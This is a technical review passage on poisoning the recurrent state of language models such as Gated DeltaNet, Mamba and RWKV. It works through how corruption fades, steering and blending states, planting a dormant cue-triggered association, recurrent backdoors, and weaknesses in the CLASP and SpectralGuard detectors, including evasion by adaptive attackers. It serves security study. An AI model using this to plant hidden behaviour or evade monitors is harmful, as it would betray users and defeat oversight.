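The write replaces the whole value under k₁, including its corrupted dimension. The corruption under k₂ survives because the model has written nothing there. The result would have been the same if the attacker had changed the first value dimension instead, because survival depends on whether the model later writes under the same key.

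The same holds in general. Let E be the difference between a corrupted state and a clean one. If both then process the same tokens, the new values cancel out and

Eₜ = αₜEₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

The error therefore fades just as other stored content does. Each step multiplies the part along the current key by αₜ(1 − βₜ) and the part at right angles to it by αₜ. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. A write can reduce the error even if its key doesn't exactly match an old one. In the example, a single full-strength write under the key (0.6, 0.8) would reduce the total size of the corruption from 5.66 to 0.80.

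The post's percentages come from comparing 4,096 or 6,144 value dimensions with 2,048 key dimensions. These are the total widths of a layer's value and key vectors, not the shape of its state. The post itself describes the 4-billion-parameter model's state as 32 matrices, each 128 by 128. Modular's *gated_delta*, which documents an implementation for Qwen3.5, also describes code that, for every value dimension, applies the decay and reads what is stored under the current key.

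Yao and colleagues measured the effect of this correction. Using inputs recorded from Qwen3.8-27B for four texts and 32 heads, they introduced one rounding error at token 256 and tracked its effect for another 7,936 tokens. They then repeated the run with a modified update in which the erase term ignored the error. Without the correction, the accumulated squared error in the outputs was 26.8 times as large for 6-bit rounding and 18.7 times as large for 8-bit rounding. Rounding affects the value dimensions as much as any other part of the state, so a correction that missed most of them could hardly have reduced the error this much.

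In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) measured how long a single change to the state lasts. They altered the state by 1% at token 1,024 in five layers of the same model and compared the result with an unaltered run on the same inputs. The difference fell to 37% of its original size after 80 to 1,382 tokens, depending on the layer, and to 10% after 2,233 to 2,937. Decay alone would have taken far longer in most layers, since the average memory spans implied by their transition factors ranged from 1,895 to 61,659 tokens. The write strength, βₜ, averaged 0.447. At that strength, one write leaves about 55% of the error under its key and four leave about 9%, not counting decay.

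The error faded quickly at first and then more slowly. In layer 46 it fell to 37% after 80 tokens but took 2,239 tokens to fall to 10%, when a constant decay rate would have taken 184. Some of the change evidently disappeared fast while the rest lingered, which would make sense if the model writes often under some keys and rarely under others. Differences in decay between heads could produce the same pattern.

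Even a change that fades from the state within several hundred tokens can last through a short answer, and its effects may continue after it has faded. Both experiments fed the clean and altered versions the same inputs, but in a running model a corrupted state changes the output, which then feeds back into the model's recurrent state and KV cache. Once the model has started generating text about cakes, that text may keep it on the topic after the original noise has gone. None of these experiments measured this feedback effect.

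### How much noise a state tolerates

According to Chtourou, noise begins to have a measurable effect at 0.1%, in the recurrent state as well as in the activations. The post has a table of results only for the activations. Research on quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits, has found that much larger errors can be almost harmless.

Kozyrev and Maiboroda rounded the weights and activations of all 496 linear layers they targeted in Qwen3.8-27B to 4 bits, including those that compute the Gated DeltaNet gates. They didn't round the state itself, but its rounded inputs introduced errors. In tests on single layers, the state was about 12.6% off, and the error stayed near that level for 32,000 tokens. The full model averaged 85.1% on five benchmarks, against 85.6% at 16 bits. Its perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose slightly, from 10.35 to 10.84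 in a 32,000-token request. Kozyrev and Maiboroda have an interest in the result because they released this compressed model, but they report where it does worse.

That state error is more than 100 times Chtourou's threshold. The two findings are compatible, mainly because they rest on different measurements. On a benchmark, any wording that leads to the right answer counts as correct, while Chtourou looked for any change in the activations or the text. The models also differ in size, and Chtourou found that random noise affected the 16-bit version less. The supposedly clean model in the first experiments already had 4-bit weights, which probably introduced rounding errors well above 0.1%, and it still answered sensibly about the Eiffel Tower. The 0.1% figure is best read as the level at which a difference becomes measurable, well below the level at which the model fails.

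Where an error occurs also matters a lot. Kozyrev and Maiboroda found that random noise of only 0.1% in the transition factor αₜ put the state 22% off, while 1% noise in βₜ put it only 0.4% off. When αₜ is close to 1, a tiny change greatly alters how long the layer remembers. A factor of 0.9999 gives a memory of about 10,000 tokens, and lowering it by 0.1% cuts this to about 900. Rounding did much less harm because it came earlier in the calculation, before the softplus and exponential functions, which compress the error. An 11% rounding error in the linear map behind αₜ left the state only 3.6% off. The layer recomputes αₜ for every token and doesn't store it in the state, so someone who alters only a saved state can't exploit this weakness directly.

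A fault in the gates can also be hard to notice. Kozyrev and Maiboroda repaired a scaling mismatch in how the serving software handled their model, which had made it compute the wrong decay and write gates in all 48 Gated DeltaNet layers. Perplexity at 32,000 tokens was better before the repair (6.86) than after it (10.84), even though the score on a mathematics competition was worse (80.8% compared with 86.7%). They suggest that the broken gate made the state retain everything, which happened to help predict that particular text.

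Yao and colleagues rounded the state itself after every token. With plain 8-bit rounding, Qwen3.8-27B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 80.6% to 71.9%, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 66.4% to 53.1%. At 6 bits, they fell to 45.0% and 20.9%. If the largest number in a row of the state is five times the typical one, 8-bit rounding adds an error of about 1% at every token, so these models kept most of their accuracy at 8 bits despite repeated new errors ten times Chtourou's threshold.

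Much of the damage came from repetition. At 6 bits, the extra prediction loss per token in the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 0.10 over the first 256 tokens after the prompt to 2.10 over the last 256 of 6,144. An attacker who alters a saved state once doesn't get this build-up. The loss at 8 bits is also avoidable. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, report a robust 8-bit state for the same 9-billion-parameter model with a different method. *DAMP* (2026) describes a way to keep accuracy close to normal at an average of 9.9 bits by protecting the key channels where errors are large and last longest.

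Yao and colleagues' own method best illustrates how much the location of an error matters. It gives more precision to heads with long memories and to the parts of the state that most affect the output. With a nominal budget of 6 bits, it restored the 27-billion-parameter model's average to 80.6%, compared with 45.0% for plain rounding. They also applied disturbances of equal size to different key channels within a head. Disturbing the most influential eighth of the channels produced 117 times as much squared error in the next read as disturbing the least influential eighth, or about 11 times as much error in magnitude.

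A model can tolerate a great deal of rounding and still be sensitive to a small deliberate change, partly because random changes are spread across the whole state. A 128-by-128 state holds 16,384 numbers, most of which have little effect on any one read. A random change of total size ε shifts the value returned by a unit-length query by about ε/√128, or roughly ε/11. A change of the same size placed entirely under the matching key shifts that value by the full ε. If the attacker cares about only one direction of the returned value, the targeted change has about 128 times the effect of random noise. Rounding errors aren't perfectly random, but they aren't aimed at a particular read. Chtourou's experiments also used random noise, so they tested the kind of disturbance that models tolerate best.

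Chtourou also argues that larger models are more exposed because their states are larger. The norm (overall size) of the state at layer 0 is 25.7 in the 4-billion-parameter model, 119 in the 9-billion one and 204 in the 27-billion one. By itself this shows little, because a Gated DeltaNet layer rescales what it reads from the state to a standard size before passing it on, so a state with numbers ten times as large can produce practically the same output. Chtourou also sets the noise in proportion to the norm, so a larger state receives more noise.

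### How this compares with a corrupted KV cache

Researchers have studied direct corruption of KV caches for longer. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Malicious Token Injection, which adds random noise to the keys in the cache, deletes them or rotates them. Despite its name, the attack injects no tokens, and it leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. The most striking result was on SQuAD, a question-answering test, where the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. On a test of classifying reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 69.5%.

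Both results used noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, 25 times the strongest setting in the paper's main list. Weaker corruption often changed nothing. GPT-2 Medium and LLaMA-2 both stayed at 60% accuracy on a paraphrase test, and a simple agent completed 33.3% of its tasks with or without the noise. Retrieved documents were more sensitive to corruption. When Hossain and colleagues corrupted the cached text of documents the model was supposed to rely on, a measure of how well its answers matched those documents fell from 0.32 to 0.29. Their noise levels are absolute, while Chtourou's are relative to the size of the state, so the thresholds can't be compared.

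An altered KV entry stays as it is until the engine discards it, but it affects only tokens that attend to that position, and the model can still use the clean entries around it. Corruption in a recurrent state fades as the model overwrites it. Until then, it can affect any read that uses a similar key, wherever in the text the original information came from.

KV-cache research has also gone further in testing real serving software. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how a single flipped bit in a shared vLLM block reached every request that read the block, because vLLM kept one copy and did not check its integrity. Those flips hit random places within the shared prefix, whereas *CacheTrap* (2025) studies single-bit flips that an attacker chooses. The equivalent test for a recurrent model would alter a stored checkpoint, send a second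 user's request through the engine, and record both the activations and the answer. Chtourou's post describes that attack but does not test it.

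## Could an altered state produce behaviour that an attacker chose?

An attacker who can write to the state of a purely recurrent model could probably make it behave as they choose, at least for the length of a short answer. Researchers have changed a model's language, tone and skills by changing only its recurrent state, though always for harmless purposes. A keyword search of one preprint server found no 2025 or 2026 paper that uses a recurrent state to make a language model behave as an attacker chooses, or to plant a change that takes effect only after a cue. The search was narrow, so it is weak evidence that no such paper exists.

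An attacker might want any of four outcomes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Outcome | Has anyone shown it in a recurrent language model? |
|---|---|
| The model forgets what it read | Yes, with trigger texts in Mamba |
| The answer drifts off topic | In a few examples, after random noise in a small hybrid model |
| The model's behaviour changes steadily in a chosen way | Yes, in benign research on purely recurrent models, but not in an attack |
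| The change stays dormant until a cue arrives | Not by altering the state; only by training the weights |

An attacker needs little control over the state to make a model forget or drift. Le Mercier and colleagues scored how well Mamba could still retrieve earlier information after reading various short texts. Seven triggers brought the score to 0, while two ordinary greetings left it at 0.17 and 0.18. The model scored 0.13 after an alarm message with an instruction to ignore the earlier text, and 0.15 after a nearly identical message with an instruction to consider it. For that pair, at least, the low scores don't seem to come from following an instruction. Random noise doesn't let an attacker choose the result either. Chtourou's model moved from the Eiffel Tower to cakes, a topic nobody had chosen.

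### What any prompt can do, a state can do

As the first section explained, a purely recurrent model that loads the state left by a document continues as though it had read that document. An attacker who replaces a saved state can therefore produce, at a minimum, any behaviour that a prompt at that point could produce, including the effects of a prompt injection.

The argument also covers conditional instructions. If a model would obey a note telling it to answer differently whenever a certain subject comes up, the state left by that note would have the same effect, which would stay dormant until the subject came up. The attack is limited by the model's memory, which can be poor over a long text. In a hybrid model, the attacker would also have to replace the KV cache.

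### Training a starting state

State tuning trains a model's starting state directly, rather than using the state that results from reading a text. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the numbers in the state until the model does well on a set of examples. In RWKV's tutorial, the examples are short texts full of emoji, and the model's replies take on the same style. The tutorial also suggests that state tuning could be used for alignment, which means shaping a model's behaviour to fit what its developers want, but it gives no measurements for either use.

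*State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of adapting pretrained Mamba models to new tasks. In the 130-million-parameter model, the starting state contains 0.45% as many numbers as the model has parameters. Training that state alone gave an average of 77.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, about three points below the 80.5 from retraining all the weights. Prompt tuning, which trains artificial token vectors placed before the input, gave 63.8. Prefix tuning, which adds such vectors at every layer, gave 68.6 despite training about 50 times as many numbers as training the starting state did.

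The results were less one-sided on other tasks. On Spider, where the model turns questions into database queries, the trained state got 51.8% right, compared with 43.6% for prompt tuning and 39.7% for prefix tuning. On SAMSum, where it summarises chats, the trained state scored 50.0 on a measure of word overlap, slightly below prompt tuning (50.1) and prefix tuning (50.6). The SAMSum scores don't fit the paper's statement that all state-based methods outperform the prompt-based ones.

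The equations explain why a trained state should be at least as good as a trained prefix. Suppose a layer starts from h₀ instead of zero. With a fixed transition factor a, its state after t tokens is

hₜ = (what the t tokens contribute) + aᵗh₀

A prefix placed before the same tokens adds a term of this form, in which h₀ is the state that the prefix produced. An attacker who writes a prefix can therefore do no more than one who sets h₀ directly. Kang and colleagues derive this for an older SSM whose transition factor is the same for every token. In Mamba, aᵗ becomes the product of the factors for the t tokens, and the conclusion still holds. The size of the measured gap is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from prefixes being harder to train rather than from a limit on the states they can produce.

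The same formula shows the main weakness of a trained state: its influence fades as aᵗ shrinks. Kang and colleagues designed state-offset tuning to avoid this. It adds a trained constant every time the layer reads its state, so the effect is equally strong at every token, and it raised the GLUE average to 78.5. An attacker who can only edit a saved state can't do the same, because the constant is part of the model's computation and isn't stored in the state.

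State tuning doesn't require the examples to be benign. Kang and colleagues list among the risks of their work that people could adapt SSMs to harmful or biased data with few resources. They didn't test this, and their tasks don't show whether a trained state could overcome a model's safety training or insert a particular false fact.

A test on a bigger model would help, but the results in *State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025) for RWKV-7 with 7 billion parameters are not evidence that state tuning works at that size. The paper reports that state tuning raises the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.1% to 76.0%. However, a footnote says that the benchmark is still in progress and that only the baseline results are valid. The paper also describes the 10% improvement as a target, and the scores for basic state tuning on all four tests equal the baseline multiplied by 1.1.

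### Shifting and blending states

A state can also change a model's behaviour without being trained. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) used a method they call state steering. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in one behaviour and recorded the recurrent state each time. They then subtracted the average state without the behaviour from the average state with it, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the result to the model's state.

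In one demonstration, researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one asking for French and the other for English. They then asked a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 model for a story about dogs and added the vector, at half strength, to its state once, at the last token before the answer. The model wrote the story in French. A vector made from a request to write about hate and a request to write about love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. Of all the published results, these are the closest to what a stored-state attacker would want, because a single edit made before the answer began produced a behaviour chosen in advance.

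These are only examples, and Paulo and colleagues don't report how often the steering worked for stories or how long it lasted. Once a model has written some text in French, that text also makes it more likely to continue in French, so the behaviour may have lasted longer than the change that started it.

They also tested steering on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using RWKV-v5 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, both trained on chat data. State steering had an effect in both models. Steering the layer activations as well increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two, possibly because changed activations already alter the state. With activation steering alone, the largest change in the probability of any behaviour in Mamba was 0.15, and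 refusal and sycophancy hardly moved. It may therefore be much easier to find a vector that changes the language of a story than one that switches off refusals.

Blending starts from states that ordinary text has produced. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) built a library of states from Mamba-2.8b, each produced by 32 examples of a simple task, such as giving a word's antonym or naming a country's capital. States from the same task were so similar that a state made from only two new examples reliably matched the right task in the library.

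Pióro and colleagues then averaged states number by number. The average of eight states, each built from four examples, worked about as well as one state built from all 32 examples in a row. They also blended a state from a counting exercise, which ended at fourteen, with a state from English-to-French translation. The model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. The blend required a weighted average, and they say they have not yet backed the result with quantitative studies.

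Blending works because the state update is linear. In a single layer, the state after two passages equals the second passage's state plus the first passage's state scaled down by the second's transition factors. In a full model this is only approximate, since each layer's input depends on the layer below. Pióro and colleagues tested the approximation on 10,000 texts, each with two 100-token passages to read and a third to predict. Combining the states with the correct scaling predicted the third passage better than a plain average or the second state alone, but worse than reading both passages in order. This suggests that an attacker who mixed a prepared state into someone else's saved conversation might add a behaviour while keeping some of the original content. Nobody has measured how much of each would remain.

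### Methods that need more than a saved state

Some steering methods act on the model while it runs. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for parts of Mamba's layer activations that limit its performance. In the 130-million-parameter model, they chose layer 20 of 24. They measured which of its 768 subspaces varied most across texts, then removed the 668 most variable ones one at a time and measured how much next-token accuracy fell. At each step, their method multiplies 435 of these subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2.

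Steering improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. The detailed figures are less consistent. For Mamba, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A separate comparison lists IFEval accuracy as 72.5% both before and after the same kind of steering, and as low as 33.5% when the wrong subspaces were chosen. Mohan and colleagues were trying to improve general performance, so their results don't show that someone could use steering to produce a behaviour of their choice.

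The table sorts these methods by what they change. An attacker who can edit only a saved state could use the first three.

| Method | What it changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training a starting state (Kang and colleagues) | Recurrent state | Once, before the text |
| State steering (Paulo and colleagues) | Recurrent state | Once, before the answer in the story examples |
| State blending (Pióro and colleagues) | Recurrent state | Once, before the next text |
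| State-offset tuning (Kang and colleagues) | What the layer reads from its state | At every token |
| Activation steering (Paulo and colleagues) | Layer activations | At every generated token |
| Subspace steering (Mohan and colleagues) | Layer activations | At every token |

The experiments on all three methods that alter the state used purely recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues excluded one candidate because it contained attention layers. It is unknown whether a steered state would outweigh an intact KV cache in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3.

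### States that no text produces

Someone who writes to a state directly can also choose states that no text produces, as the first section noted. Control theory offers a way to ask which states an input can produce. In its terms, a system is reachable if some input can drive its state from any starting point to any other in a finite time, as *Sparse Mamba* (2024) defines it. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, call this controllability and give the standard test. For a layer with N state numbers, a fixed transition matrix A and a fixed input vector b, the state is controllable exactly when the matrix

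[b, Ab, A²b, …, Aᴺ⁻¹b]

has rank N, meaning that its columns can combine to form any state.

A layer with two state numbers shows what the test measures. Both numbers start at zero and receive the same inputs, x₁ and then x₂, with b = (1, 1). If both have a transition factor of 0.9, they always stay equal. No input can produce the state (1, −1), and the matrix has rank 1. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix has rank 2 and the state after two inputs is

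(0.9x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₁ + x₂)

The inputs 0 and 1 now produce the state (1, 1), while producing (1, −1) requires the inputs 5 and −3.5. Control theorists call the sum of the squared inputs energy, and the second state requires about 37 times as much energy as the first. Someone who edits the stored numbers can write one state just as easily as the other.

The test allows any number as an input, but a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token also sets the inputs and transition factors for every channel at once, and it affects all the layers. A model could therefore pass the test in every channel and still be unable to reach most combinations of values across channels. The first section's comparison of possible states with possible texts gives an idea of how many are out of reach.

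Mabrok and Zafari measure how strongly each token in Mamba influences all later outputs. Their score combines how much the token changes the state, how long the change lasts and how much of it reaches the output. They do not work out which states text can reach. In three Mamba models, the average score in the last third of the layers was 6 to 11 times that in the first third. The paper contradicts itself on whether early or late tokens matter more. The abstract describes a strong bias towards recent tokens, but the results section gives higher scores to early ones. The score is only a rough guide for a stored-state attack, because an attacker who writes to the state directly doesn't depend on how easily a token can change it.

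Most unreachable states are probably useless, but some are very likely useful. Pióro and colleagues' averaged states worked well, although the average of two states produced by text is hardly ever exactly a state that another text would produce. Kang and colleagues' experiments also support this, because their trained states outperformed trained prefixes on most tasks, even though the prefixes' vectors didn't have to match any word and so were already less constrained than real text.

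### An association that waits for a cue

In models with matrix-valued states, the equations allow a change that has no effect until the right query arrives. Reading a state S with a query q returns Sq. An attacker who adds a value p under a key k changes the state to S + pkᵀ, so the same read now returns

Sq + p(k·q)

As with any stored value, the extra term is zero when q is perpendicular to k, and it equals p when k has unit length and q = k.

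In this example, a state holds the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0, 0) and the value (3, 5) under the key (0, 1, 0). The attacker adds the value p = (9, −4) under the unused key (0, 0, 1).

| Query | Clean state returns | Altered state returns |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (3.6, 4.6) | (3.6, 4.6) |
| (0.995, 0, 0.1) | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.9, 0.6) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (9, −4) |

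The first two queries are ordinary, and the change doesn't affect their results. The third overlaps slightly with the attacker's key, so its result includes a tenth of p. The last query is the cue. In control theory, this is a question of observability, or whether the outputs reveal the state. The attacker's addition is observable through the cue but not through ordinary queries.

This calculation doesn't cover what the model does with p. The value would enter the layer's output much as a steering vector does, and Paulo and colleagues showed that steering vectors can change a model's answers. But they added theirs at every generated token, while a dormant association would act only on tokens whose queries match, and only through one head among many. Because the layer's query weights are fixed, the attacker would need a cue text whose query points in the right direction, and queries from ordinary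 text would have to leave that direction almost unused. No published experiment has tested whether such directions exist in a trained model.

The association also fades with each token. If later writes don't change it, the fraction left after n tokens is the transition factor raised to the power n.

| Transition factor | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
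| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | practically none |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A head with a decay factor of 0.99 would lose the association within a few paragraphs, so the attacker would need to store it in one of the slowly decaying heads. Even in those heads, a single token with a decay factor near zero would erase it.

In models with an erase term, later writes can also remove the association, to the extent that their keys overlap with the attacker's. If later keys pointed in random directions in a 128-dimensional head, about 17% of the association would remain after 500 tokens, ignoring decay, at the average write strength that Kozyrev and Maiboroda measured (0.447). Real keys aren't random, and if ordinary text rarely produces queries similar to the attacker's key, it may also rarely produce keys similar to it, which would protect the association. This isn't guaranteed,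 because the layer computes keys and queries with different weights.

Models that give each channel its own transition factor create another difficulty for the attacker. Kimi Delta Attention does this, as does RWKV-7, according to the update rule that Liu and colleagues give. The key (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to the query (0.8, 0.6). If the first channel decays to half its value while the second stays the same, the key becomes (0.3, −0.8), and the same query returns −0.24p. An association that at first had no effect on ordinary reads can therefore start to alter them. A key that lies along a single channel would avoid this, but it would leave the attacker fewer cues to choose from.

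### Dormant behaviour that comes from the weights

Training a recurrent network's weights can make its behaviour depend on a cue. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba model on eleven question-answering tasks to give false answers when the prompt contained one name and correct answers when it contained another. They did this to test whether the correct answer could still be recovered from the model's activations, and they didn't alter any stored state.

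An older experiment links such a cue to the state itself. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019; not the Gated DeltaNet team) trained an agent to cross a grid without falling into holes. The agent could see only the squares next to it and used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of gated recurrent network, to track the past. Training rewarded it for reaching the user's destination in normal runs, and the attacker's destination once a special pattern had appeared.

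Showing the pattern for one step was enough to make the agent pursue the attacker's destination for the rest of the run. On grids 19 squares wide with 19 holes, the agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of runs without the pattern and the attacker's destination in 99.4% of runs with it. A normal agent succeeded in 99.5% of runs. The backdoor also activated by accident on an empty grid 23 squares wide, where the agent always went to the attacker's destination even though the pattern had not appeared.

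Yang, Iyer and colleagues traced the switch to a few memory cells whose values shifted when the pattern appeared and stayed shifted afterwards. When they changed some of these values by hand, the agent switched from one destination to the other, in either direction, and still avoided the holes. They had produced a chosen change in behaviour by directly editing a recurrent state, seven years before the work on Qwen3.5-4B. However, the network had 96 memory units, and its makers had trained it to pursue both goals. An ordinary language model has no such hidden second goal, so someone who altered only its state would have to rely on behaviour that its weights already support, such as writing in French.

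## Can monitoring detect a poisoned state?

Two preprints from March 2026 each describe a detector for texts that poison a recurrent state. CLASP screens a document before the protected model reads it, and SpectralGuard measures how strongly the model forgets as it reads. Both caught most attack texts in their developers' own tests, but if attacks are rare, most of their alarms would be false. Neither would reliably detect a change to a saved state.

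### CLASP: screening the text first

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder had seen in earlier work that Mamba's layer activations spike when it reads a trigger, and *CLASP* (2026) builds on that pattern. CLASP runs its own copy of Mamba-2.8b on the document, so it needs no access to the model it protects and can screen text for any model, including a hybrid.

Mamba-2.8b has 64 blocks, and each block outputs a long vector for every token. The developers looked for positions in these vectors that were unusually active on trigger tokens. For each block, they counted how often each position ranked among the 32 most active, and kept a position if that rate was more than five percentage points higher on triggers than on clean text in at least two consecutive blocks. Thirteen positions passed, spread over 26 blocks. CLASP records the activations at these positions, 45 numbers per token, and adds 14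 summary statistics for each of the 26 blocks, such as the mean, the largest value and the norm, for a total of 409 features. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a score for the token. CLASP flags the document if any token scores above a threshold.

The classifier gets the features of one token at a time, so that it can't memorise the wording of whole triggers. This makes some mistakes unavoidable. For example, the first word of an imitation system message looks the same as the first word of a genuine one.

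For the test, Le Mercier and colleagues made three versions of each of 2,483 résumés. One was unchanged, one contained one or two of 15 hand-written triggers, and one had harmless sentences of the same form in the same places. The triggers included commands to disregard earlier text, false reports of lost memory, and control tokens. The headline results use the 200 most informative features and are given as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks detected). For whole documents, F1 was 99.3% when all the triggers were in the training data and 96.9% when one was left out. When a whole group of five similar triggers was left out, F1 averaged 91.6%, but it was only 82.2% for the group that included the control tokens.

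The scores for new triggers are probably too high. Le Mercier and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on the test data, which nobody can do for an attack they haven't seen. The tests with one new trigger also included documents with the 14 familiar ones. Since half the attacked résumés contained two triggers, some documents in the group tests probably had a familiar trigger alongside the new one.

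The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for documents, but we can calculate one from its other figures. With about 497 attacked documents and 994 others, a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 99.4% mean that CLASP caught 494 attacks, missed 3 and raised 4 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If one document in a thousand contained a trigger, then among 100,000 documents CLASP would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 400 harmless documents, so only about 20% of its alarms would be real. Four false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the share of real alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 48%.

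Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review of flagged documents, and a person could still review 500 out of 100,000. They tested CLASP only on résumés. Its worst false alarms tended to fall on semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and role labels, so it could penalise applicants for how they write.

CLASP processes 1,032 tokens a second with a GPU and 32 processor cores, or 129 with one core. At the higher speed, an average résumé takes about 1.2 seconds, and a million-token context would take 16 minutes.

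It is less clear what the classifier has learned to recognise. Le Mercier and colleagues believe that its features capture the corruption of the recurrent state. The harmless sentences rule out position and format as explanations, but they also differ from the triggers in meaning, so the features might reflect that meaning instead. This matters because a text's meaning doesn't always predict its harm. In the tests by Le Mercier and colleagues described earlier, reversing the instruction in an alarm message hardly changed the damage. A detector that responds to meaning could therefore miss a harmless-sounding text that erases memory. No one has tested CLASP against attackers who know how it works.

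### SpectralGuard: measuring how fast the model forgets

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), a paper by a single independent researcher, describes a monitor that takes measurements inside the protected model. It tracks the spectral radius, ρ, which is the largest eigenvalue magnitude of a layer's transition matrix. In Mamba, ρ is the largest transition factor, so it measures how slowly the most durable part of the state fades.

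Bonetto derives an upper limit on how many tokens old content can survive, called the horizon bound:

H ≤ log(κ‖h₀‖ / (ε√λ)) / log(1/ρ)

Here ‖h₀‖ is the size of the old content, √λ is the size that new inputs can build up in the state, and ε is the smallest ratio of old to new content at which the old content still counts. The constant κ is 1 for Mamba. The bound assumes that ρ is the same for every token.

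Bonetto says a radius of 0.98 gives a memory horizon of 1.17 million tokens, but with ε = 0.00001 and old and new content of equal size, the bound gives 11.5/0.0202, or about 570 tokens. With the κ of 3 that Bonetto uses in one place, it gives 624. A horizon of 1.17 million would need a radius of about 0.99999. Bonetto's own estimate for a radius of 0.99 is about 1,150 tokens, and a lower radius can't give a longer memory. At a radius of 0.32, the bound gives 10 or 11 tokens, while Bonetto gives 45. If an attack does push the radius from 0.98 to 0.32, the horizon therefore shrinks by a factor of 56, from several hundred tokens to about ten. That is still enough to wipe out a document, but it is a much smaller fall than Bonetto's figures imply.

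Bonetto reports such a fall in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, using texts found by an automated search with full access to the model. Accuracy dropped by 52.5 points on recalling paired items, 45.3 on questions about long documents and 42.6 on grade-school mathematics. The introduction gives a range of 42 to 53 points for these three tasks and code writing, but accuracy on code writing fell by 36 points.

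These results need replication, mainly because the scores before the attack are implausible. Bonetto reports that the unattacked model solved 61.3% of the mathematics problems and 48.0% of the programming tasks. Language models of this size normally solve almost none of either, and Bonetto doesn't explain the difference.

A second experiment lowered the transition factors directly whenever the radius exceeded a chosen cap. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% with a cap of 0.99 in all layers, and to 2% with the same cap in a single layer. But in another experiment, the model scored above 80% whenever its natural radius was at least 0.95. A cap of 0.50 also reduced accuracy no more than one of 0.99. The intervention broke the model, but the result doesn't show that accuracy depends on the radius in the way Bonetto describes.

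The detection results come from another set of prompts, 250 from Wikipedia and 250 attacks. In a follow-up with the same protocol, Bonetto describes the attacks as texts with their words shuffled. The follow-up gives average radii for only one layer, 0.9090 for the shuffled texts and 0.9086 for Wikipedia, so the shuffled texts caused no collapse in that layer. A detector using only that layer gave false alarms on 67% of the Wikipedia texts. A classifier using features from all 24 layers reached an F1 of 0.961. Bonetto also shows a collapse in layers 4 to 10 under attack, but doesn't make clear which attack texts caused it. The F1 of 0.961 may largely measure how well the classifier tells shuffled text from ordinary prose.

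The classifier's F1 was 0.842 against attackers who knew its features and imitated normal values. Bonetto argues that an attacker who keeps the radius normal also leaves the memory intact. If so, these attackers' texts may have done little harm. The paper does not report accuracy losses for them.

Bonetto also tried the method on Zamba2, a hybrid model with Mamba-2 layers, and reports an F1 of 0.891. The average radius was 0.294 on ordinary text and 0.256 on attack texts. Both averages are below SpectralGuard's default alarm threshold of 0.30, so the threshold would have to be reset for each model.

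Based on the results, the table shows what share of alarms would be real if one text in a thousand were an attack. CLASP's false-alarm rates are calculated from its precision and recall.

| Test | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASP, familiar triggers | 99.4% | 0.4% | 20% |
| CLASP, one new trigger | 96.3% | 1.1% | 8% |
| CLASP, hardest new group | 82.6% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
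| SpectralGuard, ordinary attacker | 98.0% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| SpectralGuard, adaptive attacker | 80.0% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

Even with perfect measurements, the radius would miss some kinds of forgetting. It reflects only the largest factor, so a token could erase every channel in a layer except one and still leave the radius near 1. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack on selected parts of the state could go undetected by the monitor.

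The radius also doesn't reflect Gated DeltaNet's erase term. Each update multiplies content under the current key by αₜ(1 − βₜ) and content at right angles to that key by αₜ, so the radius is αₜ for any βₜ between 0 and 1. Text that made the model overwrite one stored fact after another would leave the radius unchanged. Bonetto didn't test a model with an erase term, although many of the large hybrids have one.

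### Can a detector rely on the model's output?

Bonetto claims to prove that no detector can catch all these attacks using only the model's output text or next-token probabilities. The theorem states that for each such detector, some input pushes the spectral radius below a critical level and passes the detector with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

As worded, the theorem is false. A detector that always raises an alarm is a counterexample, since it uses only the output and no input passes it. This detector is useless, but the theorem has no condition on false alarms that would exclude it.

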